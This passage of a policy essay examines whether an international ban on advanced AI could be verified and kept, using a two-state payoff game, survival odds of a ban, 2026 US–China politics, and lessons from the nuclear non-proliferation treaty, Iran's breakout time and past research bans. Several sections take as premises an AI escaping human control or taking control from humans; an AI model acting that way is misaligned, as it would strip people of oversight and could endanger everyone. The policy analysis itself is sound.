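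They also think the alternative is worse. MIRI researchers include a stable global dictatorship among the catastrophes they want to avoid, along with war, misuse of AI and loss of control over it. But *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* calls AI development "a race to suicide". Someone who agrees will accept a considerable risk of tyranny to stop the race, while someone who thinks, as Barnett did, that AI will probably turn out well will accept very little.

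Unrestrained AI could also lead to tyranny without any ban. Torr and colleagues argue that existing AI already strengthens authoritarian power, and more capable systems could do the work of soldiers, police and censors. In a footnote, Bostrom imagines rulers who no longer need their people's cooperation because they have an AI police force that can suppress any resistance and robots that can replace human workers. These are strong reasons to think a ban is not the only route to dictatorship, but they support limits on surveillance as much as limits on training, because a ban on more advanced AI would leave today's surveillance tools in place.

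If permanent tyranny and extinction are equally bad, universal surveillance is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from AI by more than it adds to the risk of tyranny. Only the reduction beyond what inspections of factories and data centres achieve should count in its favour. Suppose, using invented numbers, that inspections have already cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 20% to 12%, and that the tags would cut it further, to 10%. The tags are then worth having only if they add less than two percentage points to the risk of permanent tyranny.

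Yudkowsky and Soares write on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that no monitoring regime can last for ever and that the world will need some other way out. They suggest that making humans smarter could help to solve the problem of making AI safe. Under this plan, governments would not need freedom tags if they acted while training still took large clusters and researchers learned to make advanced AI safe before small clusters were enough.

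## Whether states would keep to a ban

Chip controls and inspections work only while governments want them to. Matthew Barnett expected governments to defect from a ban because advanced AI would make them rich. The prospect of wealth is a strong reason to defect if they expect to control the AI they build, but a weak one if they expect it to destroy them.

### A game between two states

Suppose two states have agreed to a ban, and each can keep it or secretly break it. If both keep it, each scores 0. If a state builds advanced AI first and the AI stays under human control, that state gains 50 and its rival loses 70, because the rival is then at its mercy. If both break the ban, each is equally likely to be first, so each scores −10 on average if the AI stays under control. If the AI escapes control, both states lose 100, whoever built it. The table shows one state's average score under three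 beliefs about how likely the AI is to escape control.

| What happens | AI is safe | Even chance of destruction | Certain destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This state alone breaks it | +50 | −25 | −100 |
| Only the other state breaks it | −70 | −85 | −100 |
| Both break it | −10 | −55 | −100 |

If both states think AI is safe, each does better by breaking the ban, whatever the other does. Both therefore break it and get a payoff of −10, when they would have got 0 if both had kept it. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies it to competing AI companies as well as countries.

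If both states put the chance of destruction at 50%, each does best by copying the other. With these numbers, the ban can hold only if each thinks the other is less than 45% likely to be cheating. If a state puts the chance of destruction at 40%, that limit falls to 22%. If it puts the chance of destruction below one in three, it does better by cheating even when it trusts the other completely.

Two rival governments will keep to a ban only if both fear advanced AI. A government that considers AI safe will break the ban, and a rival that does fear AI will break it too if it expects the first to do so.

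Penalties can deter some cheating by states that don't fear AI. Suppose winning is worth 50 and a cheater that inspectors catch in time loses 50. A state that considers AI safe then gains nothing on average by cheating alone if inspectors catch at least half of all attempts. If winning were worth 500, they would have to catch at least 91%.

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that states would cheat on a ban however dangerous they thought AI was. Arms control usually works because a cheater loses the benefits of future cooperation, but the first state to build superintelligence might become too powerful for anyone to punish. Its rivals also could not tell forbidden from harmless research in time. Since no state can know how likely its rivals are to cheat, the essay recommends choosing the option with the smallest "maximum regret", meaning the most a state could lose by choosing wrongly.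 It concludes that this option is always to cheat, because sanctions are less bad than permanent subordination.

In the game above, that rule favours breaking the ban if the chance of destruction is below about 52% and keeping it above that, so the conclusion does depend on how dangerous AI is. One reader similarly objected that a defector whose AI takes over loses along with everyone else. The essay's author conceded that the model assumes winning is worth something, but replied that a pause would encourage the most reckless to defect. This is a serious problem because the governments that see the least danger are also likely to take the fewest precautions.

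### Tax havens

Barnett drew a comparison with tax havens, which states have failed to eliminate. Havens survive partly because powerful countries tolerate them. Bermuda and the Cayman Islands are British territories, Luxembourg is in the European Union, and South Dakota attracts foreign fortunes to its trusts. Havens have often given way when a great power cared enough. Switzerland gave up most of its bank secrecy for foreign customers after the United States prosecuted Swiss banks and threatened to tax payments to banks that did not report their American clients.

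A tax haven needs little more than a favourable law and some lawyers, but a secret year-long training run on the scale of Grok 4's needs $1.2 billion worth of chips and about 56 megawatts of power, roughly half of the Cayman Islands' peak electricity demand. The chips would have to come from countries that were enforcing the ban.

Small states are unlikely to break a ban alone while training is so expensive. A great power might still protect a project abroad, much as some protect tax havens that benefit their own citizens. Governments would also have to enforce the ban much more strictly than they enforce tax rules, because a single successful AI project would defeat it, while a surviving tax haven only costs them some revenue.

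### How long a ban could survive

Even a ban that every government wanted could break down after a war or a change of leaders. If the ban has a chance *p* of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Survives 10 years | Survives 30 years | Survives 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

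The risk of a ban failing depends heavily on how many states could break it. If 20 states each had an independent 0.25% chance of breaking it each year, the total risk would be about 4.9% a year. If only two states could break it, the risk would be 0.5% a year, and the ban would have a 61% chance of lasting a century.

A ban can last forever only if its yearly risk of collapse falls fast enough that the risks over all future years add up to a finite number. If the risk starts at 5% and falls by a tenth each year, the risks add up to 0.5, and the ban has a 60% chance of never collapsing.

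Now suppose the risk falls more slowly, to half of 5% in the second year, a third of 5% in the third, and so on. The sum of the yearly risks grows without limit, so the ban would almost certainly collapse eventually. But it would still have a 77% chance of lasting a century and a 69% chance of lasting a millennium.

The risk of states breaking the ban could fall over time. If governments dismantled the chip factories, the engineers would retire and the industry would stop lobbying. Other companies would adapt to the ban, and inspectors would get better at their work.

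Other changes would increase the risk of violations. Better algorithms would let more states, and eventually small groups, train forbidden models. Leaders who had never seen an AI disaster might stop fearing one, and a country losing a war might gamble on AI to save itself. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* predicts that the risk will stay level or rise, partly because the world's computing power keeps growing, though a halt to chipmaking would stop that growth.

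The risk might well fall for a decade or two as the industry shrank, then rise as training became cheap. Under those conditions a ban could last for decades, but it could be permanent only if algorithms stopped improving before small groups could use them.

### What companies and politicians proposed in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to back an international effort to control the speed of AI development. Axios reports that the signatories thought no company could realistically slow down alone.

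In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported the proposal.

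In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He also wants to keep restricting China's access to chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Senator Bernie Sanders went much further. In May, before talks between President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* called for progress towards a treaty to ban superintelligence. In September he and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. According to his office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release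 Summary*, US policy would also be to prevent superintelligence everywhere, through international agreements, work with allies and measures such as export controls.

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill little chance in a Republican Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, but Trump could still veto the bill.

### What Washington and Beijing have done

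Trump has rejected a slowdown. In September he told the United Nations, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A week later he and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. The accord is voluntary, and Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his outside evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

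Chinese leaders have talked more about the danger but have refused to slow down. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that Xi warned in June of a "loss of control" and said a month later that countries must work together to keep AI under human control. But the government sees proposals to slow down as an American attempt to stay ahead. The *Global Times*, a state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to preserve American "hegemony".

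The United States and China have agreed on modest measures. At a summit in Washington in September, they decided to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. Trump said afterwards that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Udinmwen notes that neither side has explained how this will work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

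These measures could help in a crisis, but they do not limit training, chips or research. As of December 2026, neither government supports a slowdown, let alone a ban.

### Whether a deal is within reach

Sceptics think China would cheat. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said of China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", as quoted in Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). The National Institute for Public Policy expects Beijing to sign AI agreements to gain an advantage, because American courts would enforce them in the United States while Communist Party officials ignored them in China.

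AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that verification needs no new technology. Each country would place inspectors inside the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, work logs and code, see how the companies used their chips, and question staff. The companies would lose trade secrets, but the article argues that spies can already steal many of them.

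Such inspections would make it very hard for a known company to cheat. They would be less useful against a secret government site, which might hold tens of thousands of chips, so Sacks is right that verification would be imperfect. But verification could still make a large secret project risky enough to deter a government that also feared AI.

It is unclear how much China's leaders fear advanced AI. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) reports that China's spy chief warned in September that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's control, and that an American official thought this reflected private thinking in Xi's government. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*, disagrees. He says Chinese leaders do not see AI as a threat to humanity's existence and worry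 more that people could use it to organise a mass movement against the Party. That fear gives the government a reason to control who uses AI in China, but not to stop building it.

Other conditions favour a deal. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* counts only about two dozen leading AI developers in the two countries, most with ties to the state, and warns that cooperation will become harder as commercial networks grow. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that China already requires companies to register and test their models, so it has officials with experience of regulating AI. Carnegie also thinks both countries would gain by sharing safety tests, which would be a much easier first step than a ban.

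Some people think the United States should act first. *America First* suggests that it could slow down alone, because no other country can produce a frontier model. Trump claims a lead of one to two years, much longer than the estimated seven-month gap between released models. Even that lead would allow only a short pause, not a ten-year ban.

Lifland (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show China it was serious, then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. This plan avoids some of the distrust in the two-state game, because China would see the United States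 give something up before deciding whether to slow down too.

A deal therefore looks technically possible but politically unlikely any time soon. Both governments would probably want one only after an accident that frightened both of them, or much stronger evidence of danger.

### Forcing other countries to comply

If the United States and China agreed to a ban, they could put great pressure on other countries to join. They and their allies make nearly all AI chips, so they could refuse to supply any country that stayed out. They could also impose sanctions, or offer access to approved AI services in return for inspections.

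A country that already had chips would be harder to stop. AI Frontiers suggests cyberattacks that corrupt training data or damage chips. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, malicious software that wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching. After Israeli bombing destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its secret nuclear weapons programme. An attack on a data centre would destroy expensive chips, but it could also convince the government that it needed advanced AI for its defence.

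The threat of attack, the last resort in the MIRI draft treaty, is believable against a small country but much less so against one with nuclear weapons. Nine countries have them, including the two that would lead the ban. If either broke it, the other would have to accept the breach or risk nuclear war.

A race without a ban could also cause a war. Goldstein and Salib argue that the country in second place might attack before the leader finished, because it could face annihilation if it fought an opponent with overwhelming AI-powered weapons. They propose that the United States and China jointly back a single AI laboratory, which could remove much of the reason for a race. But that laboratory would build the advanced AI that a ban is meant to prevent.

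The danger of using force to uphold a ban would add up over time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the coalition bombed one site every ten years and that each attack had a 2% chance of starting a nuclear war. Over a century, the chance of such a war would be about 18%. A government that thought advanced AI had about a 50% chance of destroying humanity might accept that risk, but one that put the chance at 5% would have good reason to let the ban fail.

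## What non-proliferation treaties and research bans have achieved

Governments have tried for more than half a century to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, mostly without using force. Their main tool is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which supporters of an AI ban often take as a model. The treaty has probably slowed the spread a great deal but has never stopped it completely. Bans on biological weapons and on some kinds of genetic research have had weaker checks, and some of these bans failed badly.

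### The nuclear bargain

The NPT took effect in 1970 and now has 191 members. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment by the five to pursue disarmament, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's article *Three Strikes*.

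Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, check the promise by tracking nuclear material. Each country declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors measure the material, compare it with the records, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. They aim to detect within a month the loss of highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly enough for one bomb.

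In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications, checked more than 24,000 seals and ran nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days at over 1,400 facilities, or about ten days at each, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. The number of data centres above 10 megawatts is of the same order of magnitude, so an agency about the size of the IAEA could plausibly inspect the largest AI sites.

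### Kennedy's forecast

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Nine countries have them now. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) lists them as Russia, the United States, France, the United Kingdom, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, with 12,241 warheads between them in January 2025.

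Nuclear weapons have also spread more slowly since the treaty took effect. Six countries built the bomb in the 25 years before then, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. Four have done so in the 56 years since: India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. The rate fell from one new nuclear state every four years to one every fourteen, even though the science became much easier to learn.

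The treaty is only part of the reason more countries did not build nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon secret programmes. Bombs are also expensive and bring in no money. But the treaty's inspections gave each government some assurance that its neighbours were not building bombs, which weakened one of the strongest reasons to build its own.

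### How governments got round the treaty

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. Inspectors visited its main nuclear research centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year and found the declared material in order. Meanwhile, thousands of Iraqis worked on a secret weapons programme, some of them in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Inspectors discovered the programme's full extent only in 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and had to let them inspect almost any site.

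Among other methods, Iraq used giant electromagnets to separate uranium, as American engineers had done for the Hiroshima bomb. Western experts considered the method obsolete, so few people were looking for it. Inspectors enforcing an AI ban could make the same mistake if they concentrated on the latest chips, since enough older ones can also train a frontier model.

In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared sites and test dust for traces of uranium. Countries can choose whether to accept it. The challenge inspections in the MIRI draft treaty would serve a similar purpose for AI.

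In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked for a Dutch company that helped to develop centrifuges for enriching uranium. He stole the designs and took them home to Pakistan, which used them to build its bomb. Khan's network then sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, with help from workshops and middlemen in several countries. The network collapsed after American and British agents intercepted a shipment to Libya in 2003.

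Even with Khan's designs, Libya never got an enrichment plant working, because it still needed thousands of precisely made machines and people who could run them. Someone who stole a finished AI model would need only enough chips to run it. A stolen training method would be closer to Khan's blueprints, because the thief would still need a large cluster of chips to train a model.

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found that its account of its plutonium did not match their samples. North Korea threatened to leave, then froze its reactor in 1994 in return for fuel and the promise of new reactors. That deal broke down in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal the following January and tested a bomb in 2006, the first of six tests. The treaty allows a member to leave on three months' notice and does not require it to give up the nuclear equipment it acquired as a member.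 The MIRI draft would require a departing country to hand over or disable its chips, but other states would still have to enforce that.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, so they didn't violate it by building bombs. India made the plutonium for its first test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls. But in 2008, under American pressure, the group exempted India from its main restriction. A great power that wanted a friendly country's help might similarly forgive it for breaking an AI ban.

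### Countries that gave up the bomb

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, then dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. The Cold War was ending, which removed much of the threat the country had feared, and its white government was preparing to give up power. Inspectors compared its enrichment plant's records with the remaining uranium and found no sign that it had kept enough for a bomb.

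Inspectors could account for uranium because any that leaves one place has to turn up in another. They could not check the deletion of an AI model in this way.

Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his nuclear weapons programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. Eight years later, rebels helped by NATO air strikes overthrew and killed him. North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep their own nuclear weapons. A weak country might also think of Gaddafi if stronger ones asked it to give up its AI chips.

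### The treaty in 2026

The NPT's members meet about every five years to review it. In May 2026, after four weeks of talks, they failed to agree on a final document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iran's inspected nuclear sites.

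The conference was the third in a row to fail, which had never happened before, as Elbahtimy notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*. Its president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". NTI is less pessimistic because the treaty remains in force without a final document.

The disarmament half of the bargain has fared worse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026, and China is expanding its arsenal quickly. Countries without bombs have long complained that they keep their side of the bargain while the five recognized nuclear powers do not. An AI ban that let the United States and China keep better models than everyone else would invite the same resentment.

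Iran may be the next country to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* quotes a parliamentary spokesman complaining that the treaty had not protected Iran from attack by nuclear powers. In November 2026 the head of parliament's security committee said members could quickly pass a law to withdraw once the country's leaders decided to do so, according to the Bulgarian outlet Vesti.bg's *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО* (2026).

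### Breakout time and the 2015 Iran deal

NPT members may enrich uranium under inspection, and Iran does, but the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. In 2015, Iran and six world powers therefore signed on to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which set limits meant to lengthen Iran's "breakout time". Breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough bomb-grade uranium for one weapon if it decided to break its promise. As the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out, this does not include the time needed to design and make the weapon itself.

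Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, and bombs usually need about 90%. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. Enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 units, and one of Iran's old IR-1 centrifuges does about 0.9 units a year. The deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium with 5,060 of them, so one bomb's worth would take

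5,000 ÷ (5,060 × 0.9) ≈ 1.1 years.

Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* describes another important limit, a stockpile of 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to reactor level. That is about a quarter of what one bomb would take. Starting with it would save about two months, bringing the time needed close to the official estimate of 12 months.

The stockpile limits mattered because most of the enrichment work comes early. The table shows how long the same 5,060 centrifuges would take if Iran had plenty of uranium at each enrichment level.

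| Starting material | Work left for one bomb | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 5,000 units | 13 months |
| Enriched to 3.67%, the deal's limit | 1,500 units | 4 months |
| Enriched to 20% | 300 units | 24 days |
| Enriched to 60% | 60 units | 5 days |

Before the deal, Iran's breakout time was two to three months. The United States withdrew in 2018, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran kept to the limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019. Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021) puts Iran's breakout time at three to four months by December 2020. It had fallen to about one month by November 2021, according to The Iran Primer's *Iran's Nuclear Progress*. Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) cites an American intelligence estimate of "probably less than one week" in May 2025.

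American officials thought that going back to the deal would not have restored the full year, because Iran had learned too much from running better centrifuges. Iran could have shipped its extra uranium abroad, but its engineers would have kept their experience. Better AI algorithms would be just as hard to take back if a ban lapsed for a few years and governments then tried to restore it.

The deal was also designed to be temporary. Its limits on centrifuges were set to last ten years and its stockpile limit fifteen, so it could offer only a delay even if everyone complied.

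### Iran without inspectors

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was violating its inspection agreement, and Israel attacked Iran the next day. *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Iranian outlet Tabnak's text of a report by IAEA head Rafael Grossi, describes what followed. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Iran suspended cooperation in July, agreed on new inspection procedures in September, and cancelled them in November.

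A second war began on 28 February 2026. By November, inspectors still had access only to the Bushehr power plant. They could not say where Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% was, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* reports that the IAEA thinks this uranium would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. In September the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

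None of this proves that Iran is building a bomb. Iran denies wanting one, and American officials believe it halted its weapons programme in 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service. Grossi said in October that the agency had seen no sign of work to repair the bombed sites, but that satellites could not replace access on the ground (RTTNews' *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026)).

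The attacks seem to have gained less time than the deal did. Before June 2025, American intelligence thought Iran could build a complete bomb in three to six months. Afterwards the estimate rose to nine months to a year, and it was unchanged in May 2026, according to JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026). The attackers gained about six months but lost the information from almost daily inspections. Governments that bombed a data centre to enforce an AI ban might likewise lose track of the chips that survived.

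### Breakout time for AI

A proposal from September 2026 would set the limits of an AI pause in the same way. Governments would estimate how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted AI to dangerous AI, and would set limits that kept this time above two or three years. "Dangerous" means that the AI could improve itself without human help, take control from humans, or enable biological attacks. The margin is wide because such estimates are unreliable. If governments aimed for three years and the actual time was one year, they would still have that year to react.

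The proposal's main insight is that a harmless model can still be too close to a dangerous one. AI speeds up the development of its successors, so the last steps may be the quickest. Governments might therefore have to delete some existing models, and the proposal suggests GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. If someone leaked a better algorithm, governments would lower the permitted level of AI or reduce the number of chips any one organisation could hold.

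To see how these limits interact, suppose that training a dangerous AI takes 100 times as much computing as training Grok 4 did, which is what 4 million H100s can do in a year. The table shows the breakout time for a government that expels the inspectors and uses every chip it has.

| H100-equivalents it controls | Today's algorithms | Algorithms ten times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 5 months | 2 weeks |
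| 2 million | 2 years | 10 weeks |
| 200,000 | 20 years | 2 years |

If algorithms improved tenfold, governments would have to remove nine-tenths of the chips to keep breakout time at two years. At the slower published rate of improvement, threefold a year, they would have to remove nine-tenths of the remaining chips about every two years.

The biggest difficulty is that nobody knows what number should replace the 4 million. Physicists know how much uranium a bomb takes, and that amount hardly changes, but the amount of computing needed for dangerous AI is a guess, and it falls over time. Governments also can't push the starting point back below the best open-weight models.

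Even so, breakout time is a better target than a fixed compute threshold, because governments have to count everything a violator would start with and plan a response. A year's warning is useful only if other states can agree on sanctions or an attack within that year and are willing to carry them out.

### The secret Soviet weapons programme

President Nixon announced in 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and banned countries from developing, making or stockpiling them, but it has no inspectors.

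The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, hiding part of it in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on weapons that used anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the programme's scale only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

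A closed state kept a programme with a huge staff mostly hidden for about 15 years, which suggests that informants might not expose a secret AI project quickly. At current rates of algorithmic progress, a few years would be enough to defeat an AI ban.

Inspections might have helped, but they are difficult because vaccine factories and weapons factories use much of the same equipment. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the convention, arguing that they would miss cheaters and expose companies' secrets. The American government still accuses Russia and North Korea of having offensive programmes.

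The 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons has inspectors, and by 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. But Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013, so its declaration was clearly incomplete.

### Pauses and bans in genetics

Scientists have sometimes stopped dangerous work without a treaty. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that bacteria with new genes might spread cancer or resist antibiotics. Researchers seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the experiments could resume with safety precautions. The American government required these precautions in research it funded, and relaxed them as evidence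 of safety built up.

The moratorium lasted only about seven months and involved a small community of scientists who relied heavily on public funding and expected to resume their experiments. It is a good precedent for a short pause while researchers work out safety rules, but it provides little evidence about a ban that lasts for decades.

The ban on human cloning has lasted longer. Scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and dozens of countries then made it illegal to clone a person. Nobody is known to have done it, even though Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. But there is little demand for it. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, so cloning a person would probably involve many miscarriages and sick babies. The clone would also be an ordinary child who took 20 years to grow up, whereas advanced AI would be useful as soon as someone built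 it.

Editing the genes of embryos is technically easier. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to protect them from HIV. Chinese guidelines already forbade this, but he forged ethics documents and recruited couples privately. A third child with edited genes was born later. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made such experiments a crime. Nobody is known to have repeated them.

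The rules deterred others reasonably well, but they did not prevent the first violation. The authorities learned of it after the twins' birth, when journalists and He Jiankui himself made it public. For a technology that harms a few people at a time, punishing the first offender may be enough to protect almost everyone else. Punishment would be much less useful if the first offender had built an AI that nobody could control.

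### Restraint without dystopia

One reply to Matthew Barnett uses cases like these to argue that a long halt to AI need not involve a police state. In 1973 American officials expected nuclear plants to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000, but the actual share was about a fifth. Regulation made new plants slow and expensive to build, and companies started almost no new reactors between 1978 and 2013. The rest of the economy kept growing, though someone who heard in 1978 that this would happen might have predicted a war or a dictatorship.

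According to the reply, forbidden research also might not simply move abroad, because innovation depends on clusters of skilled people, investors and suppliers that are hard to rebuild elsewhere. Preventing an invention may therefore be easier than preventing other countries from copying it. Scientists have also largely avoided outdoor experiments in cooling the planet, and regulators have made it rare to deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines.

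These examples show that a lasting restriction does not always need a police state, but most of them are weak evidence about a worldwide ban. France kept building reactors while the United States stopped, and China is building many now. American utilities could also burn coal and gas, so they could stop building reactors without giving up electricity. The reply argued in 2023 that governments could not be sure advanced AI would deliver the promised wealth. That doubt is harder to maintain now that AI does days of skilled work and more than a billion people use it.

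The evidence also covers only about 50 years. Barnett has accepted that ordinary regulation might hold AI back for that long, and he mainly disagrees about much longer periods. According to the reply, a thousand-year ban would depend more on persuading each new generation to keep it than on force, since a police state wouldn't survive either if its own elite didn't believe in it. That is a good argument against relying on a police state, but if a small group could train the forbidden AI, nearly everyone would have to be persuaded.

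### How AI compares

The table compares advanced AI with three of these technologies.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Edited babies | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors can look for | Uranium and plutonium | Little that differs from ordinary laboratories | Little that differs from fertility clinics | Large clusters of chips, for now |
| How easily it can spread | Each bomb needs new material | Microbes multiply | Each case needs a new embryo | Anyone with the files can copy them |
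| Civilian value of what is forbidden | Almost none | Almost none | Small so far | Very large |
| Who could do it | Perhaps 40 states | Most states and many laboratories | Many laboratories | A few companies, mostly in two countries |
| Harm from one violation | One more nuclear state | Possibly a pandemic | Harm to a few children | Possibly human extinction |

The small number of capable actors is what seems to make AI easiest to control. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each good the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. The American chip controls have already shown how much can be achieved when supply is this concentrated.

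Chips are harder to detect than nuclear material in one respect. Uranium leaves traces that a laboratory can find in dust years later, but a cluster of chips leaves no such traces once someone moves it. Inspectors have to find the cluster itself, and satellites usually miss clusters that draw less than about 10 megawatts.

Belfield proposes an agency like the IAEA and an agreement like the NPT, under which only countries with approved AI regulation could import advanced chips. Much as in the nuclear bargain, countries would accept inspections to get something valuable. But he wants to make frontier training safe, not to end it, and a ban would have less to offer. Governments could share existing AI, as the NPT's members share reactors, but they would be withholding the most valuable civilian product, because the full economic benefits of advanced AI can't be separated from the banned technology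 in the way nuclear power can be separated from bombs.

He also says his proposals would make much less sense if better algorithms or distributed training removed the need for huge clusters. The same is true of almost any plan to control chips the way uranium is controlled.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) calls for a "new détente" between the United States and China, modelled on the agreements that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Those agreements limited nuclear tests and later the growth of arsenals, but both sides kept thousands of warheads. They are an encouraging precedent for slowing a race between rivals, but not for two great powers giving up a decisive technology altogether.

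### When one violation is enough

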